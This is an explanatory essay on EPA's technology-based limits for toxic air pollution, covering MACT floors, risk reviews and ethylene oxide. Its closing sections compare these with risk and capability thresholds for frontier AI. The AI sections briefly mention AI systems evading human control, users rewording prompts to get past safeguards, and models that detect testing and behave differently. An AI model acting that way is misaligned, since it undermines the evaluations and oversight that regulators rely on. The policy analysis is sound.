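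In the Solvent Q example, an acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 gave an air limit of 5 micrograms. If 10 million people breathe air at that limit all their lives, up to 100 will develop cancer as a result. Suppose halving the limit would prevent 50 of those cancers, all of them fatal, at a cost of $200 million. That is $4 million for each life saved, well below OSHA's $6.8 million. A cost-benefit analyst who ignored the delay before cancers appear would halve the limit, but a regulator who had already declared 5 micrograms safe would have no reason to.

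The argument depends on a credible estimate of deaths at low exposures, which regulators have for fine particles and lead. When there is little evidence of harm, regulators who use cost-benefit analysis are more likely to count the unknown benefits as zero and choose a limit that is too weak.

### Less information, or information that industry holds?

*Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating 2018) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as arguing that evidence-based regulation is impossible without assessing both costs and benefits. Taken literally, this would leave a regulator unable to act against any hazard whose harm nobody has measured. Defenders of technology-based standards say that regulators can act with less information. Whether they are right depends on which alternative those standards are compared with.

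| Approach | What the regulator must find out | Who mostly knows it | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based limit | What working controls achieve and cost, and which plants can pay | Regulated firms and equipment makers | How much harm remains |
| Technology-forcing limit | Also what firms could develop in time | Nobody for certain | How much harm remains |
| Health-based limit | Dose-response relation, exposure and each source's share | Researchers and monitoring agencies | What controls cost |
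| Emissions trading | A total for the region, and what each source releases | Firms know their releases; the total needs another method | Each plant's costs |
| Cost-benefit balancing | The harm, the controls and a money value for both | All of these groups | Very little |

A regulator clearly needs less information to set a technology-based standard than to balance costs and benefits. The information differs from what a health-based limit requires, and the regulator often needs a great deal of it. A technology-based standard also requires considerably more knowledge of each industry's engineering than trading does.

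A regulator can also check a technology-based limit more easily than a health-based one, because filter makers and competitors that pollute less have a commercial reason to contradict a firm that says the limit is impossible to meet. OSHA's record showed that a regulator can correctly predict that an industry will survive a limit and still misjudge the cost.

These advantages shrink when no competitor uses the control and no independent supplier sells it, because the regulator then has little to rely on besides the industry's own account. EPA weakened its proposed limits for organic chemicals after studying them jointly with the industry, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the change was due to better engineering or to lobbying.

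Officials also need some knowledge of harm to decide how much expense is reasonable. McCubbin (2005) argues that whether a technology counts as "feasible" or "available" depends, in some vague sense, on whether its benefits justify its costs. Colburn finds that how agencies consider cost is often obscure and hard to standardise. An agency can therefore set a technology-based limit without knowing the dose-response relation, but it needs at least a rough belief that the hazard is serious, and it may never have to state or defend that belief.

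### Why rules go stale

In her 2000 defence of technology-based standards, Wagner praised them as easy to adapt. In principle, an agency can tighten a limit whenever it finds a better control, without new evidence of harm. Blais and Wagner explain why American agencies seldom do so in *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts* (2008).

A revision has to go through the same public comment and court review as a new rule, and courts are especially suspicious of changes to settled rules. The agency is also in a weaker position than it was the first time. Firms have by then run the required equipment for a decade or more and know far more about it than officials or environmental groups do. Firms that may have favoured different options before the first rule now all meet the same limit and share an interest in keeping it. Few members of the public follow a technical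 argument about a slightly better filter. Blais and Wagner quote the scholar Richard Pierce, who estimated that the average rule stays useful for at most ten years.

Some researchers doubt that rulemaking is so slow. Jason and Susan Yackee found that American agencies completed an average of 560 rules a year between 1983 and 2006, typically taking 14 to 19 months from proposal to final rule. But those times leave out the years an agency may spend before it proposes a rule, and annual proposals in the same data fell from more than 900 in 1991 to fewer than 400 in 2005. The data also cover rules of every kind, so they do not show how often agencies tightened old pollution limits.

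Blais and Wagner suggest that ambient air standards may keep up with new science better, because groups on both sides have strong reasons to take part. News that a pollutant harms children attracts more attention than news of an improved scrubber. Environmental groups can also sue if the five-year review is late, though the lead standard still went unchanged for 30 years.

An old limit does more damage where controls improve quickly. After ten years, a limit set at the best plants' emissions will allow twice what those plants then release if their emissions halve every decade, and 32 times as much if they halve every two years.

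## Toxic air pollution since 1990: technology first, risk afterwards

Until 1990, EPA had to judge how dangerous a toxic air pollutant was before limiting it. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of that year, Congress required the agency to set limits first, for 189 listed pollutants, based on the best-controlled plants in each industry, and to assess the remaining danger afterwards.

The strictest requirements apply to "major sources", meaning plants that could emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. These plants must meet a standard that Congress called "maximum achievable control technology" (MACT). Despite the name, they can usually choose the cheapest way to comply, according to EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards for Major Sources of Toxic Air Pollutants*. For smaller plants, EPA may require only controls that are generally available.

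Within eight years of setting a MACT limit, EPA must assess the residual risk and tighten the limit if it does not protect health with an ample margin of safety. EPA must also check at least every eight years whether controls have improved, and revise the limit "as necessary". Smaller plants under the laxer standard get these technology reviews but no risk review.

Someone still has to decide which pollutants are dangerous enough to list. EPA can add a substance, and anyone may petition it to do so, but the Congressional Research Service counts only one addition since 1990, 1-bromopropane in 2022. A bill in Congress would add PFAS as a class. This programme does not require any plant to control a substance until it is listed, even if good controls are available.

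### The best-performer calculation

Congress set a minimum for existing plants, known as the MACT floor. In an industry with 30 or more plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12 per cent achieve. Suppose 40 factories release the imaginary solvent Q into the air. Twelve per cent of 40 is 4.8, so the regulator takes the best five. For every 100 tonnes of product, these five release an average of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 kg of Q, while the other 35 release 8 kg or more. The average of the best five is:

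(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ÷ 5 = 4 kg

Two of the five best plants release more than 4 kg, and even a plant that averages less will exceed it on a bad day. The regulator therefore adds an allowance for variability. One simple method is to pool the test results from the five plants and find a level that 99 tests in 100 would meet. If the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kg, that level is 2.33 standard deviations above the average:

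4 + (2.33 × 2) = about 8.7 kg

The allowance more than doubles the limit. A sixth plant that averages 8 kg could now pass many of its tests without new equipment, while a plant that averages 40 kg would have to cut its emissions by almost four-fifths. New plants must match the best-controlled similar plant, so the regulator would start from 2 kg when setting their limit.

In an industry with fewer than 30 plants, the regulator uses the best five, whatever share of the industry they make up. Suppose there are only 20 factories and the best five release 2, 4, 6, 9 and 14 kg:

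(2 + 4 + 6 + 9 + 14) ÷ 5 = 7 kg

The best three plants, which already make up more than 12 per cent of this industry, average only 4 kg. The rule therefore tends to set weaker limits for small industries, and an industry of five plants need only match its own average. How EPA groups plants matters for the same reason. If it split the 40 factories into two groups of 20 because they used different processes, it would base the limits on ten plants instead of five, and the dirtier group would get a less strict minimum.

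EPA cannot use cost as a reason to weaken the minimum. It may set a stricter limit, but only after considering cost, energy use and other environmental effects. Unlike OSHA, it does not have to show that the industry can survive meeting the minimum, which some plants already meet.

To calculate the minimum, EPA needs to know which plants are in the industry, how much the best ones emit and how much their results vary. It does not need Q's unit risk or the number of people living nearby. A factory in a desert gets the same limit as one beside a school, and that limit would not change if Q were 50 times as toxic. A factory that doubles its output is allowed to double its emissions too, as alkali works were under the British rule of 1863.

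The best plants may have low emissions partly because of something others cannot copy, such as a cleaner raw material. EPA is not allowed to ignore such advantages. A federal appeals court struck down its limits for brick kilns because the agency had considered only control equipment, although other factors also affected emissions. The calculation has a different weakness when an industry is new, because if none of the 40 factories had controls, the best five would be the ones that happened to release the least.

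### Deadlines and emissions

EPA initially identified 174 categories of industry to regulate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics*, Congress wanted standards for 40 of them within two years and for all of them by November 2000. In May 2002, EPA still had no final standards for 56 categories, which covered about 84,000 plants.

Congress had prepared for such delays. If EPA was more than 18 months late, states had to set limits plant by plant, a provision known as the "hammer". Businesses estimated that working out an individual limit would cost each plant $10,000 to $50,000, or $840 million to $4.2 billion in total. EPA was spending $17 million a year on the whole MACT programme. Industry had reason to exaggerate, but even a tenth of its lower total would have been almost five times EPA's annual spending. The agency gave plants two more years to submit the details,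 and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued over the extension.

EPA completed the last of the original standards in 2004, according to a 2007 report by its Office of Inspector General, *Improvements in Air Toxics Emissions Data Needed to Conduct Residual Risk Assessments*. By then 96 standards covered all 174 categories. The agency was more than three years late, but in 14 years it had regulated far more toxic pollution than in the previous 20 years.

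EHS Daily Advisor's *Major Findings from the Second Integrated Urban Air Report to Congress* gives EPA's estimate that factories and other fixed sources have cut their toxic emissions by 1.5 million tons a year since 1990. EPA once described a cut of nearly that size as almost 15 times what it had achieved in the previous 20 years. Total emissions of the listed pollutants, including those from vehicles, fell from 7.2 million tons a year in the early 1990s to 3.6 million in 2011.

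These figures are estimates, and the inspector general warned in 2007 that EPA needed better emissions data to assess the remaining risks. Tonnage is also a poor measure of harm, because the list includes both methanol and PCBs, and a ton of PCBs is more dangerous than a ton of methanol.

### What the risk reviews found

EPA's first risk review, for coke ovens, was due in 2001 and appeared in 2005. By 2021 the agency had reviewed 98 of the 119 categories with MACT standards, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct New Residual Risk and Technology Reviews* (2021).

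Technology reviews were further behind. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022) found that 93 of 169 categories had an overdue review in November 2021, and almost half of those were more than five years late. For 79 of the 93, the overdue review was a technology review, which does not normally require a risk analysis. EPA had started work on only 28 of the 93, 25 of them in response to a court order, a legal settlement or the inspector general.

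A combined risk and technology review takes between 34 and 74 months. EPA would have to finish about 21 reviews a year to cover 169 categories every eight years. Its staff blamed the volume of work, limited resources and competing priorities. The inspector general found that the agency had never worked out how many people it needed.

In a risk review, EPA starts with cautious assumptions and collects more detailed data if the first results cause concern. It then applies the two thresholds from its 1989 benzene rule to the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk. EPA generally requires further emission cuts if that risk is at least 100 in a million, and weighs cost and feasibility if it is between 1 and 100 in a million.

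It is hard to tell how often EPA has found a technology-based limit insufficient, because EPA's *Risk and Technology Review of the National Emissions Standards* lists the dates of the agency's reviews but not their outcomes. Two sets of summaries in the Environmental Law Reporter and EPA's own notices give some examples.

| Industry | Year of review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial sterilisers | 2006 | No change |
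| Coal- and oil-fired power plants | 2020 | No change |
| Hydrochloric acid production | 2020 | New rules on reporting, maintenance, and starting and stopping equipment |
| Refractory (heat-resistant) products | 2021 | No change to emission limits |
| Chlorine plants using mercury cells | 2022 | Ban on mercury emissions |
| Hazardous waste combustors | 2026 | Existing limits kept; new limits for two pollutants |

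These six reviews may not be typical. None of their summaries reports a limit tightened because of the remaining risk. EPA based the mercury ban on its technology review and on its power to go beyond the minimum. Where EPA made no change, the existing limit may have made the plants safe, or the agency may have decided that a risk between the two marks was too expensive to reduce.

In *What Comes after Technology*, the law professor Bradford Mank (1994) foresaw some of the difficulty. He argued that Congress had kept essentially the same health-based approach that failed before 1990 and merely moved it to the second stage. EPA had to examine the risk from individual plants but set any new limit for the whole industry. Mank proposed letting a plant seek a laxer limit if it could show that the cost was disproportionate and its neighbours were not at unacceptable risk. He would also have let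 neighbours seek a stricter limit if they could show that the existing one endangered them.

Mank was right that risk reviews would still be difficult, but delay mattered less after 1990. Before then, a plant usually had no federal limit on a toxic pollutant while EPA studied the risk. Plants have since had to meet the technology-based limit during that study. Mank's own proposal would have required a separate risk assessment for each plant that sought an exception, when EPA was struggling to complete one for each industry.

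The technology-based limits left some people at considerable risk. Using emissions data from 2014, EPA estimated that more than 472,000 people lived in areas where toxic air pollution gave them a lifetime cancer risk of at least 100 in a million. If each person's risk were exactly 100 in a million, about 47 of them would develop cancer as a result. Ethylene oxide was the main cause of the risk in most of these areas. EPA intended the assessment only to identify places that needed closer study.

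### A new toxicity estimate for ethylene oxide

Companies use ethylene oxide gas to sterilise medical equipment that heat or moisture would damage. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) recounts how the agency has regulated sterilisation plants since 1994, when it set limits for three kinds of vent. In the late 1990s several plants exploded while using oxidisers to destroy the gas from one kind of vent. Investigators found that the gas in those vents had become too concentrated. EPA could not be sure that the controls were safe, so it removed the limit for those vents in 2001. A regulator surveying controls therefore has to know what accidents they can cause as well as how much pollution they remove.

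In 2006 EPA completed its risk review and left the remaining limits unchanged. It concluded that they provided an ample margin of safety and that further controls would achieve little "at a very high cost". EPA relied on a cancer estimate from California's regulators, which built on EPA's 1985 assessment, although EPA was already working on a new assessment. Some commenters wanted the review to allow for future changes, such as new homes closer to the plants, but EPA replied that it could revisit any rule if there was enough evidence.

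EPA finished its new assessment in December 2016 and found ethylene oxide to be 30 to 60 times as carcinogenic as previously thought, according to the New York Times investigation *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026).

The effect of such a change is easy to see with solvent Q. Its unit risk is 2 in a million, so someone who breathes 2 micrograms per cubic metre for a lifetime has a cancer risk of 4 in a million. EPA could leave the limit alone. If Q turns out to be 30 to 60 times as toxic, the risk becomes:

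4 × 30 = 120 in a million

4 × 60 = 240 in a million

Both figures are above the level at which EPA generally requires further cuts, although the factory releases no more than before. The technology-based limit stays the same because it doesn't depend on Q's toxicity.

In 2021 the inspector general urged EPA to repeat its risk reviews for industries that release ethylene oxide or chloroprene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber. EPA had classified chloroprene as a likely human carcinogen in 2010 but had not conducted new reviews for most of these industries. Environmental groups then sued over the overdue technology review for sterilisers, and a settlement required EPA to complete it by March 2024. EPA also chose to do a second risk review, which the settlement did not mention.

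The resulting rule, published in April 2024, set stricter limits for plants that used more gas. Those using at least 30 tons a year had to eliminate 99.99 per cent of the emissions from their sterilisation chambers, and those using 10 to 30 tons had to eliminate 99.9 per cent. For the same amount of gas, the stricter limit allows one-tenth of the emissions. If 30 tons (60,000 pounds) passes through a vent, a plant that removes 99.9 per cent releases 60 pounds, while one that removes 99.99 per cent releases 6 pounds.

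The new toxicity estimate is uncertain. In a 2019 memorandum, EPA calculated that another plausible dose-response model could have lowered the figure by up to half, and that using the central estimate instead of the cautious upper one could have lowered it by up to two-thirds. Both changes together could have lowered it by up to four-fifths, but ethylene oxide would still be roughly 6 to 12 times as carcinogenic as EPA had once thought. Industry groups favoured an estimate by Texas regulators, but EPA rejected it and defended its own in court.

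### Can EPA review the same risk twice?

In March 2026, after the change of president, EPA proposed to withdraw the risk-based limits for sterilisers. It now argues that Congress authorised only one risk review for each industry. The Act explicitly requires repeated technology reviews but sets a single eight-year deadline for the risk review. EPA also thinks repeated risk reviews would leave firms unsure whether a limit was final. It also cites the uncertainty in the 2016 toxicity estimate to justify the withdrawal.

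In 2024 EPA reasoned that the Act requires one risk review but does not forbid another. It also cited a section that sets procedures for the "revision" of risk-based standards. EPA now says that "revision" could refer to court-ordered revisions. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026) points out that EPA has to infer the one-review rule from the Act's language and structure. Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026) calls the proposal unlawful. EPA counts 89 commercial sterilisers, while the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026) puts the number at 97 and says that 14 million Americans could be affected.

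If EPA's new interpretation prevails, later evidence of toxicity can influence a limit only through the technology review. The agency says it accepts a higher cost per ton in those reviews when a pollutant is extremely dangerous. But if better controls do not exist, or EPA considers them too expensive, a plant could continue to pose a risk that the agency would have called unacceptable in its first review. This is a particular problem for new hazards, because EPA would hold its only risk review while the evidence was still limited.

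EPA planned to issue its final rule for sterilisers in winter 2026 but had not done so by early December. ALL4, an environmental consultancy, reports that in March the agency completed a rule for makers of polyether polyols, which are ingredients of plastic foams, but left out the limits it had proposed after a second risk review.

In July 2025 President Trump exempted many sterilisers from the 2024 limits for two years, though they must still meet the older limits. Lipton and Joselow count 202 exempted facilities across all industries. The Act allows such exemptions if they serve national security and the necessary technology is not available, but the reporters found that the equipment was readily obtainable. In April 2026 an exempted steriliser in Virginia accidentally released 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, though its state permit allowed only 400 pounds a year.

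### Mercury, waste combustors and overlooked sources

A regulator can also weaken technology-based limits without disputing how toxic the pollutants are. In 2020 EPA reviewed its standards for mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants and left them unchanged. It tightened them in 2024, then repealed the main 2024 changes in February 2026.

The repeal left the original standards in place. *Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists what EPA removed: a stricter limit on fine solid particles from existing coal plants, new requirements for proving compliance with it, and a stricter mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. EPA uses the particle limit as a stand-in for toxic metals other than mercury, so it does not have to set a separate limit for each. The agency estimated that the repeal would save about $78 million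 a year from 2028 to 2037, or $69 million if it discounted future savings more heavily. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA also expected emissions of mercury and other metals to rise and retail electricity prices to stay the same.

In the repeal, EPA used its risk benchmarks to help decide whether a stricter technology-based limit was "necessary". A low risk estimate can therefore be a reason not to require better controls, even if they are available. An agency that reasons this way has to estimate the remaining harm, which brings some of the difficulty of health-based regulation back into the technology review.

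In 2025 Congress also cancelled two rules. One was a 2024 rule for tyre factories. The other required plants that release any of seven especially persistent pollutants to keep meeting MACT standards even after their emissions fell below the major-source threshold. Supporters said the second repeal would give plants an incentive to cut emissions. Opponents warned that plants could escape the strict standards and then pollute more.

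EPA's decision on hazardous waste combustors, which include incinerators, cement kilns and boilers, was less controversial in substance but came more than 12 years after the deadline. The agency issued the limits in 2005 and completed its first risk and technology review of them on 29 May 2026. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants From Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2026) concludes that the existing limits provide an ample margin of safety and that no new cost-effective controls are available.

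The same rule introduced standards for hydrogen fluoride and hydrogen cyanide, which had been missing for two decades because the original 2005 limits did not cover those pollutants. EPA expects existing plants to comply without new control devices, at a total cost of only about $2.4 million from 2027 to 2041, mostly for monitoring and paperwork.

The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposes to Limit Its Responsibility to Revise Hazardous Air Pollution Standards* analyses an April 2026 proposal for the oil and gas industry. EPA argues that it need not use a technology review to set limits for emission points it has never regulated, such as a type of vent or tank missing from the original rule. As an alternative, it proposes to set such limits retroactively. If EPA adopts its preferred interpretation, it could apply that interpretation to every industry, and equipment it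 overlooked in the original standard could remain unregulated through every later technology review.

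## Setting acceptable levels of risk for advanced AI

When EPA reviews toxic air pollution, it compares the estimated cancer risk with a level it has judged acceptable. The closest equivalent for advanced AI is a risk threshold, a stated probability and severity of harm above which a company may not develop or release a system. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) covers harms such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists acquiring biological weapons, and AI systems evading human control.

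Other industries already use such thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not happen more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the yearly risk of death a plant poses to any one member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. EPA uses the same two numbers for toxic air pollutants, but applies them to risk over a lifetime. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 7 in 1,000 over 70 years, so the British upper limit allows roughly 70 times as much risk as EPA's.

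Regulators differ much more over accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the yearly probability they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators appear to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries. Few seem to have calculated them from costs and benefits.

### Why AI has no safe dose

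To calculate a limit for the imaginary solvent Q, a regulator starts with the dose, in milligrams, that a rat can swallow without harm. AI has no equivalent measure of dose. The closest substitute is capability, meaning what a model can do, but the harm from a capability also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

AI assessors also have few past harms to study. Researchers could count leukaemia deaths among workers exposed to benzene, but AI assessors rely mostly on expert judgement and models of how a disaster might happen. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their systems can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold intelligence about likely attackers and society's weak points.

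The comparison with solvent filters is weaker still because people deliberately try to get around AI safeguards. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can reword a request that the model has refused, then tell others which wording worked. A safeguard's measured failure rate may therefore hold only until someone finds a better way around it.

The scope of a threshold is hard to define. American nuclear regulators consider people within 1 mile of a plant for one threshold and within 50 miles for another, but a cyberattack can reach any connected computer in the world. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. For harms that already occur without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes. But they find it unclear whether to measure that increase against a world without current AI or one in which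 rivals already offer similar models. If each company assumes that its rivals will release something dangerous anyway, each can report a small increase while the total risk grows.

### Computing power, capability and risk

Regulators and companies use two simpler kinds of threshold as proxies for risk. A computing-power threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on its provider. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but another order revoked it in 2025.

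A company can forecast how much computing power it will use to train a model before training begins, without testing the model. However, the figure is a very rough guide to danger. Like the tonnage rule for major sources of toxic air pollution, it determines who gets closer attention without measuring harm. A threshold based on it also goes out of date quickly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. When it was published in 2025, the experts who led the drafting warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

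A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers specified safeguards. Testers can check whether a model has reached the threshold by giving it tasks, which is easier than estimating how often someone will cause a disaster with its help.

| Threshold | Illustration | What someone must find out | Role that Koessler and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10^25 operations in training | How much computation the company used | First filter for closer scrutiny |
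| Capability | The model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon | What the model can do, and which abilities are dangerous | Main trigger for extra safeguards |
| Risk | Release may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by only a stated amount | Who would attempt an attack, how the model would help, and how much harm would follow | Foundation for the capability threshold |

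An invented case shows how a risk threshold can help set a capability threshold. Suppose a government decides that releasing a model may cause, on average, at most one extra death a year from a certain kind of attack. Experts estimate that 100 people attempt such an attack each year and that a successful one would kill 10,000. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by no more than:

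1 ÷ (100 × 10,000) = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

Testers could hardly detect such a small change. But experts might judge that a model able to correct a novice's laboratory mistakes would raise the chance by 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the acceptable increase. The company could make that ability its capability threshold and release a model that reached it only with safeguards that stopped 99 of every 100 attackers from getting this help.

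If 1,000 people a year would attempt the attack instead of 100, the safeguards would have to stop 999 in every 1,000. Errors multiply through the calculation, as they did for solvent Q. A toxicologist can reduce the error by running a larger study, but no experiment can measure how many people will attempt an attack next year.

### The case for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds focus on the harm itself. A capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless, or fail to cover one that matters. Risk thresholds can also use a common unit, such as expected deaths, so a company can avoid spending heavily on biological risks while neglecting equally serious cyber risks. A company could get that benefit just by estimating its risks and spending accordingly, but a threshold would oblige it to act on the estimates.

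A company that has spent heavily on training a model has a strong motive to decide afterwards that the model's risk is acceptable. It has less room to do so if it must name the acceptable level beforehand. A risk threshold also leaves the choice of safeguards open, so companies can adopt better ones without waiting for regulators to rewrite the rule, as they can under performance standards for pollution. But the regulator needs enough expertise to check each company's calculation, and may have to make its own.

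The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. The worst outcomes are rare or have never happened, and researchers poorly understand how AI systems work and why they fail. This also weakens the argument for a common unit. If the estimate for biological attacks is 100 times too high and the one for cyberattacks is 100 times too low, using the same unit for both will lead to too much spending on biological attacks and too little on cyberattacks.

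Another objection is that general-purpose AI is like electricity, because its maker cannot foresee or answer for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but reply that regulators can limit which harms count, as courts do when they decide liability. They think the case for risk thresholds is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and the developer serves users directly.

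Thresholds may also encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates of risk. Regulators could require outside assessors, or have each assessor estimate only one stage of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the final estimate. The remaining objection is that someone has to decide how much weight to give to human life, future generations and uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model.

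Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates would inform these decisions but not determine them. For example, a company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. The estimates could play a larger part if they became more reliable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk.

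This proposal avoids the difficulty OSHA faced over benzene, when weak evidence of risk prevented the agency from requiring anything. A company would have to add safeguards once a model reached a specified ability, even if nobody could calculate the probability of harm. But the company would have no firm basis for saying how much risk remained after adding them.

### What companies and the European Union adopted

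At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks based on capability. These covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, and a model's ability to act autonomously.

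OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds", but defined them by what a model could do. None of the three companies appeared to have clearly stated what probability of harm it would accept. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without considering how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance when attackers cannot get access to the model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likewise reports that the industry typically compares test results with capability thresholds and does not estimate actual risk.

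A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities. The tier definitions may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do. The company must also forecast when it will reach the next tier and describe the safeguards it would then need.

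Before releasing a model, the company must decide whether the risks are acceptable and justify its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withhold the model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

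The Code requires a safety margin when companies apply these criteria. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, for improvements after the assessment, and for people who get around the safeguards. EPA uses standard factors of ten for chemicals, but the Code lets each company choose the size of its margin. It also allows verbal estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical", which two companies could apply to very different probabilities.

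The Code also lets a company decide how much risk from its own product is acceptable, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. This differs greatly from American air pollution law, which requires a public official to make that judgement and lets others challenge it in court. Under the Code, though, the AI Office does receive the company's reasons.

### Certifying a failure rate

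*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that AI laws require acceptable risk without defining it in numbers or explaining how to verify it. The paper proposes a certificate modelled on aviation. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then test whether the system stays within that limit under those conditions.

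The main example is a car's emergency braking system. The developer takes a photograph in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian, makes many small random changes to it, such as added glare, and each time records the system's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical adjustment, the curve gives the probability that a change will cause an error. The developer repeats this with many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error, without anyone needing to examine the system's internal workings.

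The authority could divide the permitted failures among different conditions. For example, the limit might be one failure per billion hours. If glare is present a tenth of the time and the system fails at a rate of four per billion hours of glare, then glare accounts for 0.4 failures per billion hours. That leaves 0.6 for scratched lenses and electrical noise. Levy and Perl use this example to illustrate the procedure and have not certified a real car.

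A simpler test shows how much evidence a low failure rate requires. Suppose a system's true failure rate is p, and testers run n trials that are independent and represent actual use. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = about 3/n

After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

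| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

If a person needs one minute to judge each trial, 30,000 trials take 500 hours and 30 million take 500,000 hours. Automatic scoring is faster, but it can miss failures that take judgement to recognise. A single failure during testing also raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, from 30,000 to about 47,000.

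Levy and Perl use a more cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality, for their sampling margin. To keep that margin within 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need:

ln(20) ÷ (2 × 0.0001²) = about 150 million samples

They acknowledge that this caution could prevent developers from certifying systems that are safe enough.

Testers can use the bell curve to estimate the chance of failure around each photograph without observing many failures, but only if the curve fits. When researchers tested large language models (AI that answers questions in text) by inserting typing errors, the scores often failed the check for fit. In one comparison, the estimates still came within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures. That is a small error for a system that succeeds about 94 per cent of the time, but 0.17 points is 17 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

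### Why test conditions may not represent use

The 3/n rule requires trials to be independent and representative. People who try to misuse AI violate both conditions because they choose requests that are likely to work and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, someone who made 10,000 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Others can then copy the method, and the failure rate for that wording may approach 100 per cent. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and any input outside the tested range from their certificate. It is therefore much better suited to accidental failures in a narrow product than to misuse of a general-purpose model.

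Ordinary use can also differ from a test in ways that look trivial. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a request that kept its meaning made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A test with 30,000 requests in one format therefore gives little evidence about other formats. Trials also stop being representative if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

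Capability tests can overstate or understate what an AI system can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, explains that its test tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that a computer cannot score. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, so a good test result may exaggerate what a model can do in practice. Tests may also understate a model's abilities, because testers may not find the instructions or software that work best with it, and a determined user might find them later.

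Any update to a model can make earlier test results obsolete. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after each material change. A company that updated its model monthly would need 360,000 failure-free trials a year to keep showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

### The pace of capability growth

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

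At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The EU's Code requires companies to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if their models change materially. The experts who drafted its safety chapter suggested updating the chapter itself about every two years, during which time horizons would grow about a hundredfold. A time horizon does not measure danger, but the newest model could be well past a threshold that seemed remote at the previous review.

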